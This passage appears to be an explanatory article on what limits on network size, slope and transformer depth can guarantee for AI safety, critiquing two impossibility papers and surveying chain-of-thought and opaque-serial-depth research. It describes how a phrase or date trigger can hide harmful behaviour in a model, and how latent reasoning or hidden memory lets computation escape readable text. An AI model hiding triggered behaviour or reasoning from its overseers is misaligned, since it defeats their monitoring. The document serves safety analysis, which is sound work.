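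Limiting a network's size does little to remove the exceptions. Because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), a ReLU network can compute the spike exactly with 2n neurons in its first hidden layer and one in its second, so 21 neurons are enough for ten measurements. If a class contains a safe network with two hidden layers and has room for 20 more neurons in the first layer and one more in the second, it also contains that network with an exception added wherever an attacker chooses.

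A limit on slope works better. Suppose two functions have Lipschitz constant L and agree everywhere except within distance r of x₀. Their difference has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2L and is zero at distance r from x₀, so the functions differ by at most 2Lr at x₀. If L is 1 and r is 0.1, the exception can change the output by no more than 0.2.

### Families that are universal within a limit

A family of functions can obey a hard limit and still approximate every function that obeys the same limit. For example, if a transformer has no positional encodings, which are vectors added to the tokens to mark their places, reordering its input tokens reorders its outputs in the same way. Whatever its weights, it produces the same three outputs for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", but in a different order. Yun and colleagues proved that every such transformer has this symmetry, and that these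 transformers can approximate every continuous function that has it and is zero outside a bounded region.

Monotone networks and HardNet's projected outputs combine a hard limit with universality in the same way. In the pump example, if the controller's raw output is within ε of a correct rate between 0 and 5, clipping it to that range can't move it farther from the correct rate. The cap therefore doesn't reduce the model's ability to approximate permitted controllers.

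Small changes to a design can remove a limit like this. Adding trainable positional encodings removes the transformer's symmetry, and Yun and colleagues' theorem then covers all continuous functions on a bounded region. Designers can also impose a limit by accident. Abbasi and Hooshmand describe a type of encoding, based on the distances between tokens, that leaves some transformers unable to tell absolute positions apart. Those transformers aren't universal, but the functions they can't approximate have no particular connection with harm.

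### "The Alignment Trap"

Two recent papers argue that expressive power itself makes AI unsafe. The first, *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), claims to give five separate proofs that safe and highly capable AI is impossible. The most striking claimed result is that safe networks have measure zero, meaning they occupy no volume in the space of possible weights.

Yao defines a network's margin as the smallest distance from any input to its decision boundary, and counts the network as safe if the margin is at least ε. Yao claims in the proof that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can always push the margin below ε. This can be true when the margin is exactly ε. But if the margin is 2ε, all networks with sufficiently similar weights also have margins above ε, because the margin changes continuously with the weights, as Yao assumes in the same proof. Those networks fill a region of weight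 space with positive volume.

As another example, suppose a tiny network outputs v · ReLU(wx) + b for inputs x between 0 and 1, and any positive output is unsafe. If v and w are between −1/2 and 1/2 and b is between −2 and −1, the output never exceeds −0.75. These safe networks form a box of volume 1 in the space of weights (v, w, b).

Yao then extends the result from perfect safety to every positive tolerance. The proof treats the networks with error at most ε as a subset of those with error at most some smaller δ, but the second set is a subset of the first. Yao also reports an experiment with 50,000 random linear policies, in which 0.372 percent had a hazard probability below 0.01. The experiment doesn't refute the theorem, because it uses simpler models and a looser definition of safety. But random sampling would almost surely find no members of a set with measure zero, and this experiment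 found about 186 policies that met its definition of safety.

In another theorem, Yao concludes that training almost never reaches a safe network. But Yao assumes as an axiom that the safe set is too thin for a typical path to cross, so the theorem mostly restates that assumption. Training paths also aren't typical in this sense, because the objective steers them. For example, gradient descent on a² + b² approaches the single point (0, 0) from every start, although a random curve in the plane would almost surely miss it.

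Yao also calculates that only one of the 2^(2^m) yes-or-no functions of m bits is safe, but this assumes that exactly one function is safe. Many functions meet the boiler's requirement to shut off above 10 bar, because it allows any output at lower readings. Safe functions may still be a tiny share of all functions, but training finds accurate spam filters even though they are also a tiny share.

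Some of the paper's steps are valid. For any finite set of tests, an expressive enough family contains a model that passes them all and fails elsewhere, as the spike also shows. Yao's proof that checking for perfect safety is coNP-complete is also reasonable for rich enough classes, and it resembles the previous section's hardness result for ReLU networks.

However, Yao wrongly concludes from this hardness that an error tolerance of one in a billion is intractable for complex systems. The proof covers only tolerances below 2^(−m), where m is the number of input bits. For a tolerance of one in a billion, it therefore applies only up to 29 bits, and a computer can try all 537 million inputs of that length. For longer inputs, three billion random tests without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion. Random tests don't help against an attacker who searches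 for failures, but the theorem is only about the error rate.

Yao's broadest argument, which doesn't depend on a theorem, is that developers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for a task, yet they would need such a list to make the system safe. The pump is a counterexample. Its designers may not be able to write down the best dose for every patient, but they can write "never above 5 units an hour" and let the model learn the rest. The argument is stronger for "avoid harm", which Yao gives as an example, because nobody has a comparable formula for it.

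### The "catastrophe" argument

The second paper relies directly on universal approximation. Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, argues in four steps:

1. Almost all smooth functions are full of catastrophic points, where behaviour changes abruptly.
2. Real tasks require functions of this kind, as adversarial examples show.
3. A universal approximator can approximate such functions.
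4. Therefore every useful universal approximator must behave catastrophically.

The third step is correct, but the fourth doesn't follow from it. The theorem shows that some network is close to each catastrophic function, but Yao needs to show that every useful network is close to a catastrophic function. The family also contains a network close to each gentle function, so the same reasoning would prove that every universal approximator must behave gently.

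The first two steps would have to close this gap, and neither does. Yao bases the first on Whitney's work on singularities. For a typical smooth function with one numerical output, the singular points are isolated peaks, dips and saddles, so they don't fill the input space. The function is also flat at each of them, so a small change in the input has unusually little effect there. The second step mistakes a network's errors for features of the task. In an adversarial example, someone alters a picture so slightly that people still see the same object. The correct answer stays the same but the network's changes, which is evidence that the network has failed to match the right function.

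Yao also calculates that about 43 percent of the input space is catastrophically unstable for a network of 100 ReLUs with two inputs. This figure counts inputs close to a point where some ReLU switches on or off. The output's slope can change at such a point, but the output doesn't jump. If each ReLU has an input weight vector of length 1 and an output weight of 0.0001, shifting the input by 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.0001, no matter how many switching points are nearby.

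A later formula puts the greatest safe complexity at about 0.00003 neurons or parameters, so a single neuron would be more than 30,000 times too complex. Under the same formula, catastrophes become more common as the disturbance gets smaller, although a smaller disturbance should reach fewer switching points. Yao concedes that the failures are "often latent" and that training favours locally stable networks, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that almost every input to a large model is catastrophic.

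Both papers list capability limits among the ways forward, and the second expresses the limit as a maximum complexity. A limit on size works poorly here, because a few spare neurons are enough to hide an exception.

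## What can a transformer not compute in a single pass?

A transformer mainly can't do long calculations in a single pass when each step needs the result of the one before. Its fixed number of layers limits what it can compute, whatever its weights are. Ordinary language models therefore already have a kind of guarantee that covers the whole class, but it rules out little of what makes a model dangerous.

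### Layers

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output, and in a language model it produces one token. During the pass, the input goes through the stack of blocks described in the previous section, usually called layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers h_i for every token i. Its attention part compares h_i with every h_j, gives each pair a similarity score s(h_i, h_j), and takes a weighted average:

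a_i = Σ_j s(h_i, h_j) h_j / Z_i, where Z_i = Σ_j s(h_i, h_j).

The feed-forward part then computes a new h_i from a_i and the old h_i. A layer does this for all tokens at once. A longer prompt adds parallel work to each layer but doesn't add layers.

### Circuits of constant depth

Complexity theorists study this kind of computation with circuits. A circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates. The size of a circuit is how many gates it has, and its depth is how many of them a signal passes through on the longest route to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work simultaneously, so depth measures how long the calculation takes with enough hardware.

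A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length n. In the class AC0, the gates are AND, OR and NOT, the number of gates grows no faster than some power of n, and the depth is the same for every n. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits can't compute majority, so adding these gates lets the circuits compute more. TC0 circuits can count, sort, multiply and divide.

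Some rule has to connect the circuits in a family, because otherwise each circuit could contain the answer to an unsolvable problem for its own input length. The usual rule, uniformity, requires a simple program that prints the circuit for any given input length n.

### The single-pass theorem

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, studied transformers with d layers in which every intermediate value has at most c log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens. That is enough to point to any position in the input, but not to store the whole input in one value. They proved that a uniform family of threshold circuits can simulate any such transformer at depth

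3 + (9 + 2d⊕)d,

where d⊕ is the depth of a circuit that adds n numbers of this precision. Since n doesn't appear in the formula, the transformer lies in TC0.

The proof replaces most of the transformer with lookup tables. A function that reads c log n bits has only 2^(c log n) = n^c possible inputs. A circuit can have one AND gate for each of these and one OR gate for each output bit. Including the NOT gates, its depth is 3. With 1,024 tokens and 20-bit values, the table has about a million rows, which is large but still only n². The circuit then handles each layer as follows:

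1. Look up all the similarity scores (depth 3).
2. Add the scores to get Z_i (depth d⊕).
3. Look up each weighted term in the average (depth 3).
4. Add the terms (depth d⊕).
5. Look up the output of the feed-forward part (depth 3).

This comes to 9 + 2d⊕ for each layer, plus 3 for turning the tokens into numbers at the start. A transformer with 100 layers gives a circuit of depth 903 + 200d⊕, whether the prompt has ten tokens or ten million. Retraining would change the entries in the tables but not the depth.

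Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any design as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. Parallelism makes training on a huge scale practical, so developers have a reason to keep designs with these limits, even though nobody chose the limits for safety.

### Precision and type of attention

Earlier researchers had proved that transformers can carry out any computation at all, but they assumed unlimited precision. As with the sin(ax) rules, a single number can then store an unlimited amount of information. The survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, lists the results for more realistic assumptions:

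| Attention | Precision | Class that contains the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Looks only at one highest-scoring position | Any fractions | AC0 |
| Averages over positions | Constant | AC0 |
| Averages over positions | Grows as log n | TC0 |

Averaging many numbers requires majority gates, which is why the last row needs TC0. With constant precision, a transformer can't spread its attention evenly over a long enough input, because an equal share for each token would be too small to represent.

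Numerical precision can affect what a transformer can compute in unexpected ways. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, studied transformers with no information about token positions. With fixed-precision numbers, these can recognise inputs that contain exactly five a's, but not inputs that contain more a's than b's. With unlimited precision, they can recognise the second kind of input but not the first.

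Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that, with enough blank tokens added to the input as extra working space, constant-precision transformers compute exactly AC0, and transformers whose precision grows with input length compute exactly TC0. The width of the layers doesn't change this, and neither does raising precision beyond log n, where n is the input length. TC0 is therefore more than an upper limit for these growing-precision transformers, because they can compute each function in it with some choice of weights.

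### Five cups

The standard example of a problem that seems to lie outside TC0 is tracking the order of five objects. Suppose five cups stand in a row, and each of n instructions rearranges them in one of the 120 possible ways. The task is to work out their final order.

If every instruction just moved the cups some number of places round a circle, a TC0 circuit could add up the moves and take the remainder after dividing by five. For general rearrangements, the order of the instructions matters, so adding doesn't work.

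Merging the instructions in pairs still saves time. The first and second combine into a single rearrangement, as do the third and fourth, and so on. Each round halves the list, so 1,024 instructions take 10 rounds and a million take 20. This puts the problem in NC1, the class of problems solvable by polynomial-size circuits whose depth grows no faster than log n and whose gates have at most two inputs each. But nobody knows how to solve it with polynomially many gates in a number of rounds that stays constant as n grows.

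There is good reason to doubt that anyone will. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that every problem in NC1 can be rewritten as a problem about five cups. His proof represents a statement as a list of instructions that moves all five cups round a cycle if the statement is true and leaves them in place if it is false. If P is such a list for A and Q is one for B, the list for "A and B" is to carry out P, then Q, then undo P, then undo Q.

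If A is false, P does nothing, and undoing Q cancels Q. If B is false, Q does nothing, and undoing P cancels P. Now suppose both are true, P moves the cups through positions 1→2→3→4→5→1, and Q moves them through 1→3→5→4→2→1. The four stages together move the cups through 1→3→2→5→4→1, another cycle of all five. Adding one instruction at the end of P that reverses P's cycle represents "not A".

Each level of "and" makes the list at most about four times as long, so a formula nested log n levels deep becomes a list of roughly n² instructions, which is polynomial. With four cups or fewer the construction fails, because after a few levels the instructions cancel out whether or not the statements are true.

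So if TC0 circuits could solve the cup problem, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be equal. Most complexity theorists believe they are different. If they differ even without a uniformity rule, a transformer's failures on long lists can't be rare either. Suppose a transformer gave the right arrangement for 60 percent of random lists at every length. A user could disguise any list as a random one by inserting a random rearrangement and its reverse between neighbouring instructions, merging each of these with the instruction next to it, and adding a final random rearrangement to undo in the transformer's answer. The most common answer over many disguises would almost certainly be right, as with the faulty calculator earlier. TC0 circuits can do the disguising and the voting, so they could solve the cup problem.

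### The unproved separation

Nobody has proved that TC0 and NC1 are different. Kolaitis and Sengupta noted in August 2026 that TC0 might even equal P, the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. AI systems have since settled many problems in complexity theory, but apparently not this one. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's guide to the computer science results, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), lists no separation of TC0 from NC1.

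In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply numbers. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that such circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones, and that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he doesn't expect to live to see a proof of P ≠ NP, whether by a person or a machine. Even that proof would leave the question about the cups open, because TC0 and NC1 both lie inside P and could still be equal.

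Theorists know little about circuits even slightly deeper than AC0. According to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026), they have yet to find an explicit function that provably needs more than a linear number of gates at logarithmic depth. One obstacle is that many lower-bound proofs rely on an easily checked property that random functions have and functions in the circuit class being studied lack. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, TC0 contains functions that nobody can efficiently tell from random ones, so no such property can exist for TC0. However, Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, points out that the proofs of VP ≠ VNP use diagonalisation, an old technique that should avoid this obstacle.

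A widely held belief about hardness can also be false. The exponential-time hypothesis, from 1999, is that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes time exponential in the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with a faster algorithm. If someone found a similar shortcut for the cups, the best-known example of a single-pass limit would disappear. A safety case that relies on TC0 ≠ NC1 should therefore present it as an assumption.

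Some limits don't depend on this assumption. A constant-precision transformer provably can't compute majority for all input lengths. A transformer also provably can't do general planning, discussed below, in a single pass.

### Inputs that fit in a real model

The theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, but products cap input length. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256k tokens as an example. A window of that size holds at most 262,144 one-token instructions, and 18 rounds of merging are enough to combine them.

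A transformer could in principle carry out those rounds in successive layers. After round k, each position would hold the combined effect of the last 2^k instructions. In the next round, it would attend to the position 2^k places back and combine that position's result with its own, using a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs. If each round took two layers, a network with 36 layers could track the cups correctly for every list that fits in the window. Training might not find the right weights, but the theorem doesn't rule them out.

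Merrill and Sabharwal state this caveat and add that transformers may easily solve even the excluded problems when n is small. The theorem gives no input length at which a particular model must start to fail. To know whether a deployed model can do some calculation in one pass, an engineer needs a separate bound for that model's number of layers, its precision and the input length.

Designers can also change the number of layers, for example by having a transformer run the same block of layers repeatedly. Svete and colleagues show that if the number of repeats grows as log n, such a model can solve the cup problem at every length without extra weights. Outsiders may not know how deep a commercial model is, because the big laboratories have stopped publishing exact layer counts, according to a comment on Computational Complexity (2025).

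The theorem also guarantees less than safety requires. If TC0 and NC1 differ, every transformer gives the wrong arrangement for at least one list of instructions. This doesn't rule out a model that plans harmful acts successfully nine times in ten, since such a model also makes mistakes.

### Harmful behaviour that needs little depth

Suppose an attacker wants a model to behave badly whenever a certain 20-character phrase appears. At 8 bits per character, the phrase is 160 bits long, so one AND gate with 160 inputs, some of them negated, can recognise it at a given position. To find the phrase anywhere in a text, a circuit needs one such gate per position and an OR gate to combine them.

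The harmful behaviour can then be any function in TC0. If f is the normal function and g the harmful one, a circuit can compute both in parallel and use a few more gates to output g when the phrase is present and f otherwise. The combined function is therefore in TC0 whenever f and g are. A date can also serve as the trigger, because a constant-depth circuit can compare two numbers. Limiting depth does not prevent such triggers, and catching them is a separate problem.

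Repeating memorised material needs just as little depth. If a model has stored instructions for making a poison, it can produce them by matching the last few tokens against the stored text and looking up the next one. Many other kinds of harm probably need little depth too. To flatter a user, for example, a model may only have to copy the opinion in the prompt and add some praise. Checking a long proof correctly takes far more serial computation, so a tighter depth limit could remove useful abilities well before it removed flattery.

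Merrill and Sabharwal raise the possibility that the limits of parallelism help learning by constraining the hypothesis space, but they say they have no evidence for this. Any benefit for safety would need a different argument, because the theorem classifies functions by how much serial computation they need, and harmful functions occur at every level.

### Planning in one pass

Long, silent planning is the harmful ability that the limit most plausibly excludes. The general planning problem is to decide, given a starting situation, a set of possible actions and a goal, whether any sequence of those actions reaches the goal. Merrill and Sabharwal list this problem among those that a single pass can't solve.

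This exclusion doesn't depend on TC0 ≠ NC1. A computer can simulate any transformer covered by the theorem using memory that grows only as log n. Planning is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory, and theorists proved in the 1960s that some of those problems need more than logarithmic memory.

But the hardest planning problems can require extremely long plans. For example, a puzzle with 40 switches can have rules that force the solver to go through every combination to reach the goal, which takes about a trillion steps. Planning a theft or a cyberattack rarely involves anywhere near that many. If a plan has at most three steps and there are 100 possible actions, only about a million plans exist, and a constant-depth circuit can check them all in parallel. The model may not need to search at all if it has memorised a plan from its training data.

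A single pass is therefore poorly suited to working out a long new plan in which each step depends on the results of earlier ones, though it may be enough for a short or familiar plan. But a model that writes intermediate text before answering, called a chain of thought, gets a new pass for every token.

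## Do step-by-step reasoning, memory and tools remove the limit?

Step-by-step reasoning, memory and tools remove most of the limit. Every token a language model writes becomes input to its later passes, so a model that writes 1,000 tokens before answering has run 1,000 passes in sequence. The limit on a single pass therefore does little to restrict what the whole run can compute, though it still restricts how much the model can compute between one written token and the next.

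### Text as working memory

A single pass probably can't track the row of five cups through arbitrarily many instructions. With a chain of thought, the model can write down the current arrangement after each instruction. Each pass then only has to find the last arrangement, find the next instruction and apply it. A thousand instructions take a thousand tokens but no extra layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal extended this idea to Turing machines in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any algorithm. It has an unlimited tape divided into cells and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. At each step, a fixed table of rules determines the machine's new state, the symbol to write and the direction to move, based on the current state and the symbol under the head.

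The transformer has nowhere to store the tape itself, so it writes one token per step to record what changed: the new state, the symbol written and the move. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how it then works out which symbol is under the head:

1. Add up all the moves so far to get the head's position.
2. Find the most recent step at which the head was in that position.
3. Read off the symbol written at that step.

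Suppose the head starts at cell 0, writes A and moves right, writes B and moves right, then writes C and moves left. The moves add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the head is now at cell 1. It was last there at the second step, when it wrote B, so it now reads B. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a fixed number of layers can do this however long the tape gets.

### Power by length of chain

In this construction, a transformer that writes t tokens can do anything a Turing machine can do in t steps. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved upper limits on what a transformer can do. A transformer that reads n tokens and writes t makes n + t passes, each of which attends to at most n + t positions, so an ordinary computer can simulate it in roughly (n + t)² operations. These results and those in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey give the following scale.

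| Length of chain for an input of n tokens | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| No chain | At most TC0 |
| About log n | Still at most TC0 |
| About n | The cup problem, and anything a Turing machine solves in about n steps |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly P |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can solve |

A chain of log n tokens adds so little because the number of possible chains is only polynomial in n. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^(log₂ n) = n^(log₂ V) chains of length log₂ n. A constant-depth circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would generate next. With a real vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, though, there are n^17 chains, far too many for any circuit that could be built. The result describes how computational power grows with n, and it doesn't show that a ten-token chain is useless in practice.

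Little of the restriction remains when the reasoning can be polynomially long, because P contains practically every calculation that people run on computers, harmful or not. A guarantee based on P would exclude only what no ordinary program can do in a reasonable time, such as breaking good encryption without the key, if the usual cryptographic assumptions hold. Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large model for polynomially many passes probably takes too much compute to be practical, but that limit depends on how much compute is available.

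*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives a similar result for transformers with constant precision. With T steps of chain of thought, they can solve any problem a circuit of size T can solve. In the paper's experiments, chain of thought greatly improved accuracy on rearrangement problems and repeated squaring, especially for models with few layers.

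These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. A guarantee that covers the whole class still fails if even one setting of the weights is harmful.

### Real attention and limited context

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses idealised attention that gives weight only to the highest-scoring positions. Real transformers use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proved that softmax transformers can also simulate any Turing machine if their chains of thought are long enough. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026), that construction slows the machine down exponentially.

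Brösamle and Eckstein found a construction whose chain grows only in proportion to the machine's running time, even when the model rounds its numbers, but the number of layers and their width must grow with the logarithm of the running time. They calculate that a common 16-bit format is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10^38 tokens, so rounding is not an obstacle in practice.

They also studied models that summarise their own work. When the text gets long, the model writes down the machine's tape, state and head position, then continues with only this summary in its context. The context then needs to grow only with the memory a calculation uses, instead of the number of steps. Limiting the context window therefore doesn't limit how long the model can calculate.

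To test this, Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by systematic trial and error. One 12-layer model wrote summaries and trained only on puzzles whose solutions took at most 4,096 tokens. It then solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, each of which takes one million to nine million tokens.

### External memory and tools

A fixed context window still imposes a limit in principle. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) points out that a deterministic language model that reads only texts of bounded length is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. That number can be enormous, since a window of 262,144 tokens, with the same vocabulary of 131,072, can hold 2^4,456,448 different texts.

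External memory removes even this limit. Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model, to a memory that it could read and write, and showed that the combination exactly simulates a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine's program. Prompts supplied the instructions, and the model's weights stayed the same. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) objects that software outside the model did some of the computing when it parsed the model's output. The paper shows that a language model can simulate a universal Turing machine without this software if its chain of thought can be as long as necessary.

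For systems in use, the ability to run code matters more. A model with a code interpreter can track the cups by writing a few lines of code that start with the cups in order, apply each instruction in turn and print the result. The interpreter will work through a million instructions almost instantly. Writing such a familiar program may take the model very little serial computation. The combined system can compute whatever the interpreter can within its time and memory limits, even if the model writes no chain of thought.

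The designer can restrict the tool instead. If the interpreter stops every program after ten seconds and has no network access, those limits apply to any program any model could write. Like the mechanical cut-off on the boiler, they are simple enough to check and don't depend on the weights. But they limit only resources and channels, so a program that stays within them can still compute a harmful result and print it.

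### Removing the chain

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, use the single-pass limit to work out how much a model depends on its chain of thought. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can reach on it. They then prove three theorems that hold for every transformer, however it was trained:

- Necessity: if the chain is swapped for something that doesn't depend on its content, such as filler tokens, the model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling.
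- Depth: a model can beat the ceiling only to the extent that its chains differ from those that a constant-depth circuit could write.
- Locality: once the chain is finished, a constant-depth circuit can get the answer from the question and the chain at least as accurately as the model does.

All three follow because a fixed number of passes is still a constant-depth circuit. For example, reading filler and then answering takes only one pass, so it can't outperform the best constant-depth circuit.

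The theorems hold unconditionally, but the ceiling for a particular task may depend on an unproven assumption. The cup problem's ceiling is low only if TC0 and NC1 are different. If they turned out to be equal, the ceiling would be 100 percent, and the theorems would no longer show that a model needs its chain of thought to track the cups.

In their experiments, He and colleagues used the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, so guessing is right 1.7 percent of the time. Small transformers that learned to write each intermediate arrangement got every answer right on lists of up to 128 instructions. When the researchers replaced these steps with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent. Models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer also needed the intermediate steps. On lists of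 32 instructions, they scored 71 to 80 percent with the steps and less than 2 percent without them.

Models that never wrote a chain could track about 8 instructions with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. This fits the idea that depth limits a single pass, but depth can't explain every failure in these experiments. Models whose chains skipped some of the arrangements did no better than guessing, although four layers were enough to track about 30 instructions without a chain. The theorems don't rule out success here, so training probably failed to find the right weights.

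He and colleagues also tested four open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They let each model finish its chain of thought, replaced the chain with filler, and made the model answer immediately. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. On AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-32B, fell by 82 percentage points on the 2024 problems and 69 on the 2025 problems.

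Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning chain changed accuracy by at most 0.045, whereas shuffling its individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain. When Qwen3-32B kept only the first half of its chain on the 2024 AIME problems, it got 33 percent right, and that half already contained the answer in 38 percent of cases. This matches the locality theorem, since one pass can copy an answer from the text but can't carry out the missing reasoning.

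Nobody knows the ceilings of these benchmarks, so the losses show only how much these four models relied on their chains. A transformer trained to answer at once might do better. On MATH-500, the models got between 13 and 33 percent right without a chain, and the largest did best. The researchers also described the rearrangement problem in words to several Qwen3 models. Without a chain, none scored above 3 percent, even with only four instructions. The models did equally badly on easier versions of the problem that constant-depth circuits can solve perfectly, so the single-pass limit doesn't explain these failures.

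The same reasoning applies to a model that checks someone else's chain in one pass. He and his colleagues argue that it can do this only if each step follows easily from the input and a few earlier steps. The cup chain qualifies because each arrangement depends only on the one before it and one instruction, so the checker can test all the steps in parallel. If the chain gives only the conclusion, a one-pass checker has to solve the problem itself.

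### Opaque serial depth

A long enough serial calculation has to pass through written tokens, which is useful for safety because people may be able to read them. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can carry out without passing through a point that people can read.

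To calculate it, they treat a whole run of the model as one circuit, with the output of each pass wired to the inputs of later ones. Each gate either combines two numbers, for instance by adding them, or applies a function to one number. They mark the points that count as readable, normally the tokens, and look for the longest path that doesn't cross one. Strictly, the definition uses the shallowest circuit of polynomial size that computes the same function. Without the size limit, almost any model would count as shallow, because a giant lookup table could replace it.

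Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, but any circuit that computes the right function gives an upper bound. One of the paper's examples is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (depth 1) and applies the ReLU (1), which makes 2.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four inputs by weights (1), adds the four results in pairs (2) and applies the ReLU (1), which makes 4.
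- The output multiplies four inputs by weights (1) and adds the results (2), which makes 3.

The total is 9. With eight neurons in each hidden layer, each of the two sums would take three rounds of pairing, bringing the total to 11. Adding a third hidden layer of four neurons to the original network would make the total 13. Depth grows in proportion to the number of layers, but only with the logarithm of their width.

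Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models. T is the number of tokens in the context.

| Model | Upper bound for T tokens | Upper bound at full context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling its context adds just 20 sequential operations per token. If it writes 10,000 tokens, it can carry out up to about 117 million operations in sequence, but no more than 11,662 between one token and the next.

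The bound follows from the architecture and holds for every setting of the weights, so it is a guarantee about the whole class. Unlike the TC0 theorem, it also gives a figure for a real model at a real context length.

### Other architectures

The guarantee can disappear when designers change how information moves between passes. In the comparison by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, L is the number of layers, D their width, T the number of tokens and K the number of unwritten reasoning steps.

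| Architecture | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer with a readable chain of thought | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D |
| Latent reasoning | K · L(log T + log D) |
| Black-box memory | No bound in terms of L, T and D |

A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each token to the next, so a calculation can continue along the whole text without appearing in it. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its last internal vector back into the first layer instead of writing a token. If Gemma 3 27B worked this way for 1,000 steps, the bound on its depth would rise from 11,662 to about 11.7 million. With a black-box memory, the model stores internal vectors and continues from them in later conversations, so a hidden calculation can go on indefinitely. A memory that holds only readable text does not increase the depth.

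The definition of opaque serial depth depends on the function a model computes, not on how software runs it. Mamba, for example, usually runs as a recurrent network, but *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) points out that a parallel circuit can produce the same outputs with only a logarithmic increase in depth. Mamba's opaque depth is therefore only moderately higher than that of a comparable transformer.

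### The case of DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma, also from Google, shows that what counts as readable can matter a lot. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions, it passes on the current draft and, for each position, a vector that people can't read directly.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper bound on the model's opaque serial depth. The bound is 608,016 if the information passed between rounds is unreadable and 23,571 if it is readable. These are 28.6 and 1.1 times the 21,235 of the corresponding ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B. The larger figure assumes DiffusionGemma runs all 48 rounds, but it usually stops after 12 to 16.

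To find out which figure is more appropriate, Engels and colleagues reduced each vector to the few tokens it favoured most. When they kept only tokens with a probability above 3 percent, the model did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science tests. Even in the early rounds, more than 85 percent of these tokens matched or resembled tokens at or near the same position in the final text. This suggests that the vectors mostly carry readable guesses about the answer.

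The final text can still leave out a step. In one test, the researchers asked the model to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. In some runs it put the 3 in a draft, used it to calculate the following numbers, and then replaced it, so the finished text didn't show the digit the model had used. Engels and colleagues also warn that their findings depend on how this model was built and trained, and that heavy reinforcement learning could make a future model's vectors much harder to read.

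### Deciding what counts as readable

Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a stricter rule in September 2026. Tokens count as a readable bottleneck if:

- the model first learned to produce them by imitating material that people can understand, which includes code and images
- developers haven't added outputs without such a meaning, for example internal vectors
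- developers haven't changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a different kind of data.

Developers can apply this rule before training, when they can still choose another design. DiffusionGemma has high opaque depth under this rule, despite the evidence that its vectors are mostly readable. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that methods for interpreting such vectors can fully replace a written chain of thought, and they expect these methods to work less well on larger models.

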